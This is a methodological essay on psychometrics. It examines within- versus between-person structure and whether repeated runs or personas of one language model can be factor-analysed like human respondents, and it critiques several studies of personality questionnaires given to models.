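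Even when the averages agree, the group correlation can differ considerably from a particular person's. In dataset 4, the average correlations between positive and negative affect were −0.33 within persons and −0.26 between them. The within-person correlation had a standard deviation of 0.28 across people, so a value of −0.6 or zero would not be unusual for an individual.

People also differ in how long their moods last. *DTVEM-RE* (Bhattacharya, 2026) reanalysed ratings from 40 outpatients with anxiety or depression, who gave a median of 113 answers each. It estimated how strongly each patient's rating of feeling down, worried or energetic predicted the next one. Two statistical methods gave similar estimates for each patient, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92, but both used the same ratings, so any chance fluctuations in the ratings affected both. The paper's model, which lets patients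 differ, predicted new ratings modestly better than the alternatives it was tested against.

### Generalising without ergodicity

Fisher and colleagues write that group findings generalise to individuals only if the process is ergodic. Adolf and Fried, in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability* (2019), reply that this condition is too strict. They describe a continuum between ergodic and non-ergodic processes, and between these extremes the two structures may still have the "conditional equivalence" that Voelkle and colleagues proposed.

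One of their examples is a drug trial. People with the same disorder differ in many ways that affect their recovery, so the process is not ergodic. But if researchers assign people to the drug or a placebo at random, these differences balance out on average. The difference in recovery between the two groups then estimates the effect of the drug within the average person, provided the effect is stable over time. The drug may still not work for everyone, since a drug that helps most patients and harms a few can have a positive average effect.

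Adolf and Fried add that changes over time deserve as much attention as differences between people. For instance, two feelings may be related differently within a day than from day to day. An analysis that doesn't separate these timescales will misdescribe both relationships, even for a single person.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Fisher and colleagues' original article also describes a continuum, and it recommends modelling other influences and grouping people who vary in similar ways. Adolf and Fried accept that unconditional ergodicity is the exception in psychological data, and that conditional equivalence may not always be useful, depending on how many conditions researchers have to impose. If the structures match only after researchers account for almost everything that distinguishes one person from another, they can no longer learn much about an individual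 from the population.

### Linking the two levels through a theory

Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, accept that researchers generally can't infer one structure directly from the other, but argue that a theory can still connect the two. For example, much of the evidence that smoking causes cancer came from comparing people, although the disease develops within each person. A theory of what happens within individuals predicts patterns at both levels, and researchers can reject it if either prediction fails.

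Their main example is a mathematical model of panic disorder in which bodily arousal makes a person feel threatened, and feeling threatened increases arousal. This loop can escalate into a panic attack. If the person flees, the feeling of threat subsides, but they come to believe that arousal is dangerous and that they can't cope without escaping, which makes further attacks more likely.

Borsboom and Haslbeck simulated four weeks in the lives of 500 people. Everyone followed the same equations, but people started with different beliefs about how dangerous arousal is and whether they could cope without fleeing. About 20% developed panic disorder. The simulation produced three kinds of result:

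- **Within one person:** how arousal and perceived threat in one minute predict their values in the next.
- **Between people:** how symptoms such as panic attacks and avoidance correlate across the 500 people in the last week.
- **Both levels combined:** people in whom perceived threat was more strongly linked to arousal a minute later tended to have more severe symptoms.

The first two patterns involve different variables on different timescales, so there is no reason to expect them to match, but both follow from the same model. An earlier version predicted that panic attacks would always occur with persistent worry and avoidance. In a large survey, some people had occasional attacks and no other symptoms, so the researchers added the belief about coping without escape to the model. They used data about differences between people to correct a theory about processes within a person.

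This kind of inference is weaker than estimating a person's structure from data, because many theories can predict the same pattern. It also works better from processes within a person to differences between people than the other way round. A theory about differences between people assumes that some process operates within each of them but usually does not specify which, so it rarely predicts how one person will vary. The Big Five, for example, include no equations for anyone's daily behaviour.

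### The amount of variation and its structure

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variance that lies between people, and it cannot show whether the within-person and between-person structures agree. Two items with an ICC of 0.27 could correlate at 0.5 both within and between people, so the structures would agree even though most of the variance lies within people. With an ICC of 0.90, the items could still correlate at 0.5 between people and −0.5 within them.

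*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence about how much of the variance lies between people, but not about whether the two structures agree. It used three Reddit posts from each of 1,667 users, all from different forums, and extracted features from each post in two ways, one based on word lists and the other on a language model. GPT-4o then used the features to answer questionnaires as if it were the post's author, giving scores on 26 dimensions of personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk. On average, 26% of the variance in scores lay between users with the word lists and 28% with the language model.

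Harry and colleagues attribute the remaining 72 to 74% to people's changing states, but this share also includes measurement error, which may be large. When they scored the same posts with both methods, the two sets of scores for each dimension correlated at only 0.06 on average. Some of the variation does seem to reflect context, since both methods gave higher neuroticism scores to posts in a depression forum than to posts in a general one.

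Even the 26% may overstate the stable differences between users because, as Harry and colleagues acknowledge, the variance of users' averages includes sampling error. If scores were completely random with a variance of 1, averages of three posts would have a variance of 1/3. Using that as the between-person variance would give an ICC of (1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 0.25, almost the same as the reported value. A large within-person share can therefore come from an instrument that measures very little. The share also doesn't measure how the 26 dimensions are related at either level.

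Researchers therefore have to test for agreement separately for each construct, and the choice of items can affect the result. In the same Dutch dataset, the average within-person and between-person correlations between positive and negative affect differed by 0.04 for high-arousal feelings and by 0.20 for low-arousal ones. Testing requires repeated answers from each respondent and enough respondents to see how much they differ. Language models can easily supply repeated answers, but researchers still have to decide whether 1,000 runs of one model are 1,000 respondents or one respondent measured 1,000 times.

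## Are repeated runs of one model many people, or one person measured many times?

Before analysing 1,000 runs of one language model, a researcher has to decide whether the model is comparable to a population or to an individual, a question that Peereboom and colleagues raise. The model might resemble a population because countless people with different views and styles wrote its training data, so sampling an answer might be like picking one of them at random and asking. Peereboom and colleagues accept that the model could equally be like a single "average" individual. They assumed a population for their own study, and point out that nobody can validate a questionnaire on one individual.

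Lin rejects both comparisons. All runs of a model share the same parameters and training history, so they do not vary independently as people do. Lin cites experiments by Aher and colleagues (2023) in which simulated participants failed to reproduce the "wisdom of crowds", where the average of many people's guesses is more accurate than most individual guesses. The effect depends on independent errors, which cancel out when averaged, and the simulated participants' errors were not independent. But Lin also doubts that a researcher can treat a model as one participant and average its answers, because the answers shift with temperature, wording and software updates. A companion paper, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), uses the term pseudoreplication for analysing single responses as if they came from independent participants, which counts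 repeated measurements of one unit as separate units.

Test theory gives a more exact answer than these general arguments about language models for one common way of collecting runs, which uses a fixed prompt and a new conversation for each item.

### Erasing the respondent's memory

Classical test theory divides an observed score O into a true score T and a random error E:

O = T + E

The true score is the average that repeated measurements would approach. This definition comes from astronomy, where observers can measure a star's position many times and treat the measurements as independent. It is hard to apply to people, because they learn, get tired and become familiar with the test.

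*Functional Thought Experiments* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2002) describes how Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick dealt with this problem in 1968 by borrowing a thought experiment from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. An interviewer asks Mr. Brown whether he is in favour of the United Nations, erases his memory of the question, and asks him again. Mr. Brown is unsure of his view, so he sometimes says yes and sometimes no. After many rounds, the proportion of yes answers gives his probability of saying yes. Lord and Novick called the distribution of answers a person would give under these conditions a propensity distribution.

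Borsboom and colleagues call this a functional thought experiment. Without the imaginary repetitions, the term "true score" would have no meaning when applied to people, but the thought experiment doesn't support or refute a theory.

With a language model, a researcher can carry out the experiment. Answering a question does not change the parameters, so opening a new conversation removes every trace of the previous one, provided that any memory feature is off. For some models the researcher can even skip the repetitions, because the software reports the probability of each possible answer. (If the model writes out some reasoning before it answers, the probabilities depend on that sampled text, and repeated runs are the practical way to estimate them.)

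In the earlier example, the model answers the item "I worry about things" with 3, 4 or 5, with probabilities of 0.10, 0.70 and 0.20. Its true score on this item is 4.10, and the variance of its answers is 0.29. All of that variance is error variance, because the true score is the same in every run. "Error" is the classical term for whatever changes when the same respondent faces the same question under the same conditions, so it does not mean that a 5 is a mistake. The true score is only the average answer under this prompt, so it does not imply that the model worries.

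Asking 1,000 times estimates the 0.70 to within about 0.015. More runs would make the estimate more precise, but it would still describe one model under one prompt.

This variation also differs from the kind studied with P-technique. Someone who fills in a questionnaire every evening is more tired on some evenings than others, and tiredness can affect several answers at once. The model itself does not change between two fresh-context runs.

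Psychometricians have disagreed about whether people have propensity distributions. In *On the sampling theory foundations of item response theory models* (1990), Paul Holland contrasted two readings of the probabilities in test models. John's 0.70 probability belongs to John himself on the "stochastic subject" reading, and to a randomly selected person on the "random sampling" reading. For a language model with fixed parameters, the stochastic-subject reading is true by construction, because the same parameters produce the 4s and the 5s.

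### Why answers from separate conversations do not correlate

Let x₁ and x₂ be a model's answers to two items, each asked in its own conversation with the same model, prompt and settings. Neither answer is part of the input for the other, so the probability of any pair of answers is the product of the separate probabilities:

P(x₁ = a, x₂ = b) = P(x₁ = a) × P(x₂ = b)

It follows that the average of x₁x₂ equals the average of x₁ times the average of x₂, and the covariance is the difference between these two quantities:

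Cov(x₁, x₂) = E[x₁x₂] − E[x₁]E[x₂] = 0

This holds for every pair of items, including pairs with nearly the same meaning. Even if a model answered "I worry about things" and "I am often anxious" with the same probabilities, the two columns of answers would still be uncorrelated.

The pairing of answers into rows is also arbitrary. Pairing the seventh answer to one item with the 812th answer to the other would be as valid as pairing it with the seventh, and no real factor could depend on that choice.

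Cronbach's alpha is therefore zero in expectation, since the average correlation between items is zero. Classical reliability is also zero, because it is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences in true scores, and a single respondent has only one true score. Even a model that gave almost the same answers every time would have an alpha around zero.

Runs that put each item in a fresh conversation cannot reveal a population, even if the model contains one. A defender of the population view could say that the 4s and 5s come from different characters in the training data, and that each draw samples one of them. A new character would then answer each item. A row of 50 answers would be like a questionnaire that 50 strangers filled in by answering one item each, so the covariance between items would still be zero.

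### Finding factors in noise

In a real table of such runs, the correlations will not be exactly zero. With 20 items and 1,000 runs, there are 190 correlations, typically around 0.03 in either direction, and nine or ten of them will be significant at the 5% level. Alpha will usually be within about 0.05 of zero.

Researchers often use eigenvalues to decide how many factors to keep. An eigenvalue measures how much variance a dimension accounts for, in units of one standardised item's variance. A popular rule is to keep every factor whose eigenvalue exceeds 1, on the grounds that a factor should account for more variance than a single item does.

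The eigenvalues of a correlation matrix add up to the number of items, so with 20 items their average is exactly 1. If all the correlations were exactly zero, every eigenvalue would be 1. Chance correlations push some above 1 and others below. For k unrelated items and n rows, the largest should be close to

(1 + √(k/n))²

With 20 items and 1,000 runs, the largest eigenvalue is (1 + 0.141)², or about 1.3. Nine or ten of the 20 eigenvalues will exceed 1, so the rule gives nine or ten factors where there are none. Collecting more runs does not solve the problem, because even with a million runs, when the largest eigenvalue would be only about 1.01, roughly half of the eigenvalues would still be above 1.

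Parallel analysis avoids this mistake. The researcher generates many random tables of the same size, records their eigenvalues, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than, say, 95% of the corresponding random ones. This should usually find no factors in fresh-context runs of one model. The researcher can also make the random tables by shuffling each column of the real table separately, which preserves each item's distribution of answers.

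### Settings that rows can share

The covariance is zero only if the model, prompt and settings are the same in every row. If a setting varies between rows, items whose average answers change with that setting will correlate. Differences between people's averages add to the covariance in a pooled table in the same way.

Temperature can have this effect. For example, a model's most probable answer to each of two items might be 5. At temperature 0 it would always answer 5, but at temperature 1 it might answer 4 instead on 30% of runs for the first item and 40% for the second. If half the rows used each temperature, the two items would correlate at 0.21, even though they never appeared in the same prompt. Twenty items with this average correlation would have an alpha of 0.84, as high as a good scale has with human respondents, but they would be measuring the temperature setting rather than a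 trait.

Reused random seeds can also create correlations. If a researcher uses seed 7 for every item in row 7, the software starts from the same random number each time, so an unlikely answer to one item may coincide with unlikely answers to others. An update to a commercial model halfway through data collection would have a similar effect, because the rows before and after it would come from different models. Researchers can also make the rows differ deliberately by assigning each one its own persona.

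When the respondents are distinct models, by contrast, independent run-to-run noise can hide a factor but doesn't create one. Plisiecki and colleagues asked each item in a separate request at a temperature of 1 and kept the sampling noise on purpose. They reasoned that independent noise weakens the correlations between items, which makes any structure shared across models harder to detect. For example, if two scores would correlate at 0.60 across models without noise, and noise makes up 20% of the variance of each, the observed correlation will be 0.48.

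### What changes in a single conversation

When the model's input includes its earlier answers, the derivation no longer applies, because x₂ can depend on x₁. Answers in the same run can then correlate even if all settings are constant.

The model may repeat its most recent answers or stay consistent with them. Alternatively, a run may settle early on one character and keep to it. Milička (2024), in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, provides terms for the second idea by distinguishing the model, or "substrate", from the entities it simulates. The prompt starts a simulation, and each sampled token develops it further. A run that happens to begin with high answers to two items about parties might continue as an outgoing character, while another run might become reserved. On this account, the entity in each run is the candidate for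 a respondent, and all the entities share the same model.

Suppose half the runs produce an outgoing character who averages 4 on each extraversion item, and half produce a reserved one who averages 2. If each character's answers have a variance of 1, the items correlate at 0.5 across runs, and a 20-item scale has an alpha of 0.95. Factor analysis could then describe how the runs differ. This would support treating runs as a kind of population, although the factor would only describe differences among the characters that one model produces under one prompt.

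Unlike a person, a run has no character of its own before the first answer, because the input up to that point is the same in every run. A person's mood exists before the questionnaire begins and can affect the first answer as much as the fiftieth. In a run, later answers depend on earlier ones only through the text. If a researcher copied all the text of run 7 through item 10 into a new conversation, the model would assign the same probabilities to the answers on item 11 as it did in run 7, whereas copying one person's first ten answers onto another person's form would not make the second person answer like the first.

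To tell the possible explanations apart, a researcher could randomise the order of the items in each run and check how the correlation between two items depends on the distance between them. If each answer correlates at 0.5 with the one before and nothing else links them, items five places apart will correlate at only 0.03. Lin notes that models tend to give more weight to recent text as a conversation gets longer, which would favour this kind of decay. Reverse-keyed items help too, because repeating a number is different from being consistent about its meaning. The predictions below are for answers before flipping:

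| What happens within a run | Correlation as items get further apart | Forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items |
|---|---|---|
| The model repeats recent numbers | Falls towards zero | Go up and down together |
| The model stays consistent with the meaning of recent answers | Falls towards zero | Move in opposite directions |
| The run leans towards one end of the scale | Stays about the same | Go up and down together |
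| The run settles on one character | Stays about the same | Move in opposite directions |

An experiment would give better evidence than correlations. The researcher could write the first answer into the conversation, choosing 1 or 5 at random, and let the model answer the rest. Any difference in the average answer to item 30 would be an effect of the first answer. If a forced 5 on "I am the life of the party" raised answers to related items throughout the questionnaire and lowered answers to their reverse-keyed versions, that would be good evidence that runs settle on a character. If the forced answer affected only the next few items, a local explanation would be more plausible.

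### Three GPT models and two personality questionnaires

Peereboom and colleagues gave people and GPT models the HEXACO-60, which measures six dimensions of personality with ten items each, and the Dark Side of Humanity Scale, which has 42 items on traits such as sadistic cruelty. Each model run answered all the items in one prompt, and the temperature varied between 0 and 1 across runs. Answers from the same run could therefore be related because earlier answers affected later ones and because they were all generated at the same temperature.

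There is clear evidence that the answers within a row were not independent. On the HEXACO-60, four items for GPT-3.5-Turbo and two for GPT-4 were almost entirely predictable from the other items, with squared multiple correlations of around 0.9. Chance would give values of around 0.15 for 60 unrelated items and about 400 rows.

The correlations among the models' answers did not form the expected factors. In the confirmatory analysis of the HEXACO-60, GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers implied correlations between factors greater than 1, which is impossible, and the software found no solution for GPT-4. The exploratory analysis kept seven factors for both people and GPT-4, and five for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The human factors mostly matched the theory. For both GPT models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, although GPT-4 also had two small factors with a few related items on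 honesty or emotionality. Neither model's answers to the dark-trait questionnaire were suitable for factor analysis.

Some runs may lean towards one end of the scale, which may explain part of the first factor. When a run leans towards agreement, reverse-scoring shifts all its answers to reverse-keyed items in the same direction, so those items correlate with each other. But forward-keyed items should then load on the factor with the opposite sign, and most of them did not load on it.

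To test whether the varying temperatures had produced the odd factors, Peereboom and colleagues collected another 401 responses from each model at each of ten fixed temperatures. These showed no sensible structure either, so any stable correlations that remained likely came from carry-over within the response. Some of the factors may also be noise. Peereboom and colleagues chose the number of factors by inspecting a plot of the eigenvalues and counting those above 1, but with 60 items and about 400 rows, chance alone can produce eigenvalues of up to about 1.9. The same problem affects the human sample, where the analysis found seven factors instead of the expected six.

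Peereboom and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires do not validly measure the human traits in these models, and that the traits may not exist in them. The first conclusion is well supported for differences between runs, but the second doesn't follow from a missing factor. If a model had a perfectly stable disposition towards honesty, its true scores would be the same in every run and no honesty factor would appear, just as P-technique finds no factor for a trait that never changes in a person. So we would expect these results both from a model with no such trait and from a model whose trait is fixed.

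They argue that even if a model is an individual, its scores for honesty and for dark traits should correlate negatively, as they do across people. In their human sample these correlations ranged from −0.33 to −0.57. For GPT-4 they were −0.22 to −0.24, and for GPT-3.5-Turbo they were 0.40 or 0.41. The argument depends on a relationship between people also holding within one individual, which happens only under special conditions. GPT-3.5-Turbo's four correlations were also nearly identical, which suggests that a single influence, such as temperature or a response bias, affected all the scales together.

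Peereboom and colleagues propose comparing the variance between responses with the variance within them to settle whether a model is a population. This comparison would show whether answers in the same run are correlated. If they were independent, the variance of the run averages would equal the average item variance divided by the number of items. It would usually be larger if the model settled on a character in each run or repeated its recent answers, so a larger variance would not by itself distinguish between these explanations.

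### Humour styles with and without earlier answers in view

*Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation* (Münker, 2025) comes closer to testing the derivation because it gave models the same questionnaire with and without their earlier answers in view. Six open-weight models, with 7 to 123 billion parameters, each answered the 32-item Humor Style Questionnaire 1,000 times. The questionnaire has eight items for each of four styles: affiliative, self-enhancing, aggressive and self-defeating. In one condition, every item came in a fresh context. In the other, the model also saw the previous five questions and its answers to them.

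Münker compared the models with 1,071 people and with two artificial tables, one of which contained random digits. In the other, each item had the same average and spread as in people's answers, but the items were unrelated to each other.

| Source of the answers | Cronbach's alpha on the four scales |
|---|---|
| 1,071 people | 0.79 to 0.84 |
| Random digits | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Unrelated answers with human averages and spreads | 0.08 to 0.12 |
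| Six models, fresh contexts | 0.01 to 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B, five earlier answers in view | 0.46 to 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, five earlier answers in view | 0.30 to 0.55 |
| The other four models, five earlier answers in view | 0.06 to 0.24 |

In fresh contexts, the models' alphas average 0.10, the same as for the artificial tables, as expected under independence. However, the artificial values are oddly far from zero. With eight unrelated items and 1,000 rows, alpha should usually fall within 0.05 of zero on either side, but all eight artificial values are positive. Something in the calculation may have shifted them upwards, so the artificial tables are a better standard of comparison than zero. Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model is an exception, with all four values between 0.18 and 0.21. This is unlikely to be due to chance, and one possible cause to check is a shared setting, such as a reused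 seed.

The "fingerprints" in the title are the 496 correlations between the 32 items. Münker compared fingerprints by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and around 0 for unrelated ones. Different samples of 100 people had an average similarity of 0.82. Two fingerprints of pure noise should typically have a similarity of about 0.045 above or below zero. In fresh contexts, the 15 pairs of models had a typical similarity of 0.048. Münker describes the largest, 0.093 between two Llama models, as strong. But among 15 pairs of pure noise, the chance of at least one value that far from zero is more than 40%.

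Münker also used exploratory graph analysis, which clusters items by their correlations. It recovered the four styles in the human data. In fresh contexts, it found four to seven clusters for the models it could analyse, with items from different styles mixed together. The derivation predicts no real clusters. Running the same analysis on the random digits would show how many clusters the method finds by chance.

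Münker concludes that language models represent psychological constructs in fundamentally different ways from humans. The fresh-context results can't support this. If a model exactly reproduced the human distribution of answers to every item, its answers would resemble the second artificial table, which also has low alphas.

The condition in which models could see their earlier answers is more informative. Alpha rose sharply for two of the six models, so seeing earlier answers can make a model's answers on the same scale correlate more strongly. The questionnaire cycles through the four styles in a fixed order, so the previous item on the same scale is always four places back and in view. Alpha could rise on scales with few reverse-keyed items if a model simply repeated recent numbers. It could also rise if the model kept its answers consistent with its earlier descriptions of its humour.

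The fingerprints are not enough to tell which of these happened. Two models became slightly more similar to people than chance would suggest (0.16 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.13 for the larger Mistral model), but the similarity between Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B was −0.02. This is hard to reconcile with their alphas, which imply that items on the same scale were positively correlated in both models, unless correlations between items on different scales had opposite signs in the two models. Repeating the study with the items in random order and with a longer or shorter history would show whether the higher alphas depend on the items' content or only on their positions.

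## What kind of variation do personas create?

When a researcher asks one model each item in a new conversation and keeps the prompt the same, answers to different items do not correlate. Researchers who want to factor-analyse a single model therefore usually change the prompt from row to row, most often by using personas, which are short descriptions of characters for the model to answer as. All the answers in a row then share a description, which the researcher can reuse to get more answers from the same persona, whereas nothing distinguishes one run of a fixed prompt from another.

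### Making respondents out of descriptions

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, built a sample of this kind for 18 models. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a peer-reviewed version in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. Every prompt combined an item with three interchangeable parts:

- one of 50 short biographies from a dataset of dialogues, such as that of a person who likes gardening, photography, travel and baking pies
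- one of five introductory phrases, such as "Thinking about the statement"
- one of five wordings of the answer scale

The combinations give 50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 profiles, and each profile is one row of data. Under every profile, the models answered 419 items from two Big Five questionnaires (300 and 44 items) and 11 scales of related qualities such as aggression and creativity. Each item had its own prompt. The researchers recorded the most probable answer option rather than drawing one at random, so the rows differ only in their prompts.

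Large instruction-tuned models gave consistent scores. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.95 on all five traits of the longer questionnaire for both GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, a Google model. Alphas this high are possible in fresh contexts because the prompt differs from row to row. Scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.90 on average, about 0.5 higher than the correlation between scores for different traits. Models without instruction tuning were far less consistent. PaLM 62B had alphas between −0.55 and 0.67, and scores on the two questionnaires hardly correlated in the untuned Llama 2 models.

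### What the correlations describe

Within one persona, answers from separate conversations are independent of each other, so their covariance is zero. The law of total covariance then leaves only the covariance between the personas' average answers:

Cov(x₁, x₂) = Cov(f₁(D), f₂(D))

Here D is the description in a row's prompt, and f₁(D) and f₂(D) are the model's average answers to the two items under that description. The correlation depends on the functions f₁ and f₂, which come from the model's parameters, and on the descriptions. The researcher chooses the descriptions, and so decides how much the rows differ and in what respects.

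Suppose a model gives a higher answer to "I am talkative" if the description calls the character outgoing, and a higher answer to "I worry about things" if it calls the character anxious. Nothing else affects either answer. Half the characters are outgoing and half are anxious. If outgoing and reserved characters are equally likely to be anxious, the two items are uncorrelated. If 20% of the outgoing characters and 80% of the reserved ones are anxious, the same model produces a correlation of −0.6 between the items.

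Suppose the descriptions mention only whether a character is outgoing. If reserved characters still score higher on worrying, the correlation comes from the model's own association between being reserved and worrying. A factor analysis would treat this correlation the same as one the researcher had put into the descriptions.

In *The use of ChatGPT for personality research*, De Winter, Driessen and Dodou (2024) had GPT-4 write 2,000 personas and then had a later version of GPT-4 answer questionnaires as those personas. When they repeated the study with four new sets of 2,000 personas, including realistic characters and film characters, the correlations between traits depended on the set. Human samples can have the same problem, since a survey of nurses may give different correlations from a survey of the general public, but people have their traits before a researcher selects them.

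The number of rows can also overstate the number of independent respondents. Serapio-García and colleagues had 1,250 rows but only 50 biographies, and two pairs of biographies use almost the same sentences in a different order. If the phrasing of the instructions and the answer scale made no difference, each biography would produce 25 identical rows. Chance correlations between unrelated items would then be around 0.14, as with 50 independent respondents, rather than around 0.03, as with 1,250.

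Serapio-García and colleagues considered ordinary factor analysis unsuitable for their data, partly because the biographies repeated from row to row, which left too little random individual variation. They still ran an exploratory analysis on 13 models, extracting five factors from each. In Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, more than 72% of the items loaded on the expected factor. For two other models the figure was below 45%, although one of them, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, had mostly excellent reliability.

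### Conflicting results on the five factors

Studies with different personas have reached opposite conclusions about whether one model's answers show the Big Five. De Winter and colleagues found the five factors clearly, while Sühr and colleagues did not. *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours* (Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow, 2024) reports both kinds of result from GPT-4, depending on the personas used.

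| Personas | Rows | How the model received the items | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Winter and colleagues: characters written by GPT-4 | 2,000 | All 10 together, averaged over 10 repetitions | Five clear components |
| Petrov and colleagues: short generic biographies, GPT-4 | 150 | One at a time, in fresh contexts | Loadings similar to people's, except for neuroticism |
| Petrov and colleagues: demographic profiles of real people, GPT-4 | 1,000 | One at a time, in fresh contexts | Estimation of the five-factor model failed |
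| Sühr and colleagues: short biographies, three models | 100 | In fresh contexts or in one conversation | No clear set of five components |

De Winter and colleagues obtained the clearest positive result with the shortest questionnaire, a ten-item version of the Big Five Inventory with two items per trait. In absolute value, every item loaded between 0.84 and 0.97 on its own component, with the expected sign, and no more than 0.21 on any other. But the two items for a trait are roughly opposites, such as "is reserved" and "is outgoing, sociable", so a model that gives them opposite answers will produce a component for each pair if the pairs are not too closely related to one another.

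Both items also appeared in the same prompt, so the model could make its second answer consistent with its first. De Winter and colleagues randomised the item order and averaged over ten repetitions, which reduces the effect of any particular order but doesn't stop the model from making later answers consistent with earlier ones. Giving each item in a separate conversation would prevent this.

The items grouped into traits as expected, but the traits correlated with one another differently than they do in people. Extraversion and conscientiousness correlated at −0.26 among the personas, compared with 0.21 in published research on people. Extraversion and psychopathy correlated at 0.50, compared with 0.01. The personas hardly differed in conscientiousness. Their average for doing a thorough job was 4.89 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.23. The analysis standardises the items, so these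 small differences counted as much as the larger differences in extraversion.

Petrov and colleagues provide the most useful comparison because they changed the personas but kept the model, items and procedure the same. GPT-4's responses had an alpha of at least 0.70 on all 13 scales with generic biographies, but on only four with demographic profiles. The demographic profiles gave age, sex, ethnic background, country, education, occupation, income and family situation, which are only weakly related to personality. The generic biographies more often mentioned habits and feelings, and Petrov and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the difference.

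Another reason is that a demographic profile describes a group. Many people share an age, a sex and an occupation but differ in extraversion. GPT-4 gave one answer per item for each profile, at a temperature of zero, so its 1,000 rows may be more like group averages than individual people. The Big Five describe differences between individuals, and the averages of demographic groups might not show the same five factors. Petrov and colleagues compared the rows with individuals from a British survey that had 123,828 complete responses. It would be fairer to average the answers of people with similar profiles and factor-analyse those averages.

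Their results also show that a factor model can fit well when there is little structure to explain. With demographic profiles, most of GPT-3.5's loadings were below 0.50, yet one common measure of misfit was 0.06, the same as for people. If items barely correlate, a factor model with low loadings leaves only small errors. Another fit index, which compares the factor model with one in which no items correlate, was worse for GPT-3.5 (0.57) than for people (0.75).

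Sühr and colleagues gave a 60-item questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Only GPT-4 showed some separation between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, and none of the models produced five clean blocks of correlated items. Some of the disorder could be chance, since 100 rows are few for 60 items. Analysing random samples of 100 people would show how much disorder chance produces. Chance is unlikely to account for all of it, because Llama 2's answers correlated strongly, but not in the expected groups.

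Sühr and colleagues also created rows without a biography. They fixed the answer to the first item at one of the five options and had the model answer the other 59 items in the same conversation. Llama 2's answers then formed two components, so a single number in the prompt may be enough to create structure between rows. They did not trace how the fixed answer affected each later item, so it is unclear whether Llama 2 adopted a character or repeated numbers.

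### Did the descriptions already contain the traits?

Some of the biographies that Serapio-García and colleagues used nearly state the answers to questionnaire items. One person is "usually very shy", another says that people notice how organised they are, and a third rarely goes out because of depression and anxiety. De Winter and colleagues' first set of characters includes a software engineer whom GPT-4 described as quiet. For a later set, they told GPT-4 to describe the characters in Big Five terms. If five components appear in such data, the model may simply have matched words in the descriptions to words in the items.

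*From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) used a more direct source, the Big Five answers of 816 real people. If a model repeats these answers, it will also reproduce the human correlations between them. Its answers to other questionnaires are more informative, but their correlations can also come from the Big Five answers. For example, a model might base its answers about loneliness only on a person's extraversion and its answers about stress only on neuroticism. Loneliness and stress would then correlate because extraversion and neuroticism correlate among the 816 people.

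Researchers can separate the model's contribution from that of the descriptions in several ways:

- **Score the descriptions first.** People who have not seen the model's answers rate each description on the five traits. If these ratings already have the same correlations as the model's answers, the answers are weak evidence of links that the model makes.
- **Assign attributes independently.** If being outgoing says nothing about whether a character is anxious, a correlation between answers on the two must come from the model.
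- **Change one attribute and keep the rest.** Any effect on items about other traits comes from the model's reading of that attribute.
- **Shuffle real people's scores.** The researcher gives each persona one person's extraversion, another's neuroticism and so on. This removes the human correlations between traits while keeping the range of scores on each.

Even when researchers assign attributes independently, they can easily make them correlate by accident if they then remove implausible personas. Removing retired 20-year-olds, for example, makes age and retirement correlate among the personas that remain. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, sampled 2,000 combinations from 26 kinds of attribute and then discarded 856 that were incomplete or inconsistent. Researchers can check for these correlations before the model answers anything.

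In a separate experiment, Serapio-García and colleagues changed one trait at a time by adding adjectives such as "talkative" or "silent" to the 50 biographies, setting the trait to one of nine levels. In 11 of 12 models, scores for the chosen trait followed its level closely, with average rank correlations of at least 0.80. This is unsurprising because the researchers had matched the adjectives to the qualities that the questionnaire measures. The effects on the other traits are more informative about the model. In one version of Flan-PaLM, openness stayed near the middle of the scale when the researchers changed other traits, while conscientiousness and neuroticism moved more. Some of these effects may come from the choice of words, though, because an adjective can describe more than one trait.

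A design can produce differences between personas only if their descriptions contain information. But if the descriptions vary in known and independent ways, the researcher can subtract what they contributed to those differences.

### How much of the variance lies between personas?

Four studies from 2026 measured how much a model's answers depend on the persona and how much they vary when the persona stays the same. Their figures range from 0.17 to 0.997, but the studies estimated different quantities.

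In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with personas that had low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms, and in a default condition without a persona. They used three versions of each description and about 50 runs per combination. Each run produced a score from 0 to 36 on a 12-item ADHD questionnaire. Persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in scores, the choice of model for 0.3% and the version of the description for 0.5%. The residual 6.8% was mostly variation between runs under the same conditions.

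This share depends heavily on how far apart the researchers placed the personas. The average scores were 1.2 for the low persona, 18.5 for the moderate one and 29.0 for the high one. Judging by the reported standard deviations, persona would explain about 94% of the variance if the three personas were equally common, but only about 71% if the low persona were left out, even though the models' answers would be just as stable.

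*Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026) reports an even higher figure, an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.997 over 30 calls. The model tested, JEV, returns a probability for each answer option and never generates text. It answered 24 questions about values in English and Arabic, as Saudi personas, as American personas and without a persona. The units were the 1,200 different prompts, not the personas. A model that ignored the persona could also have a high ICC, because its average answers would differ from question to question.

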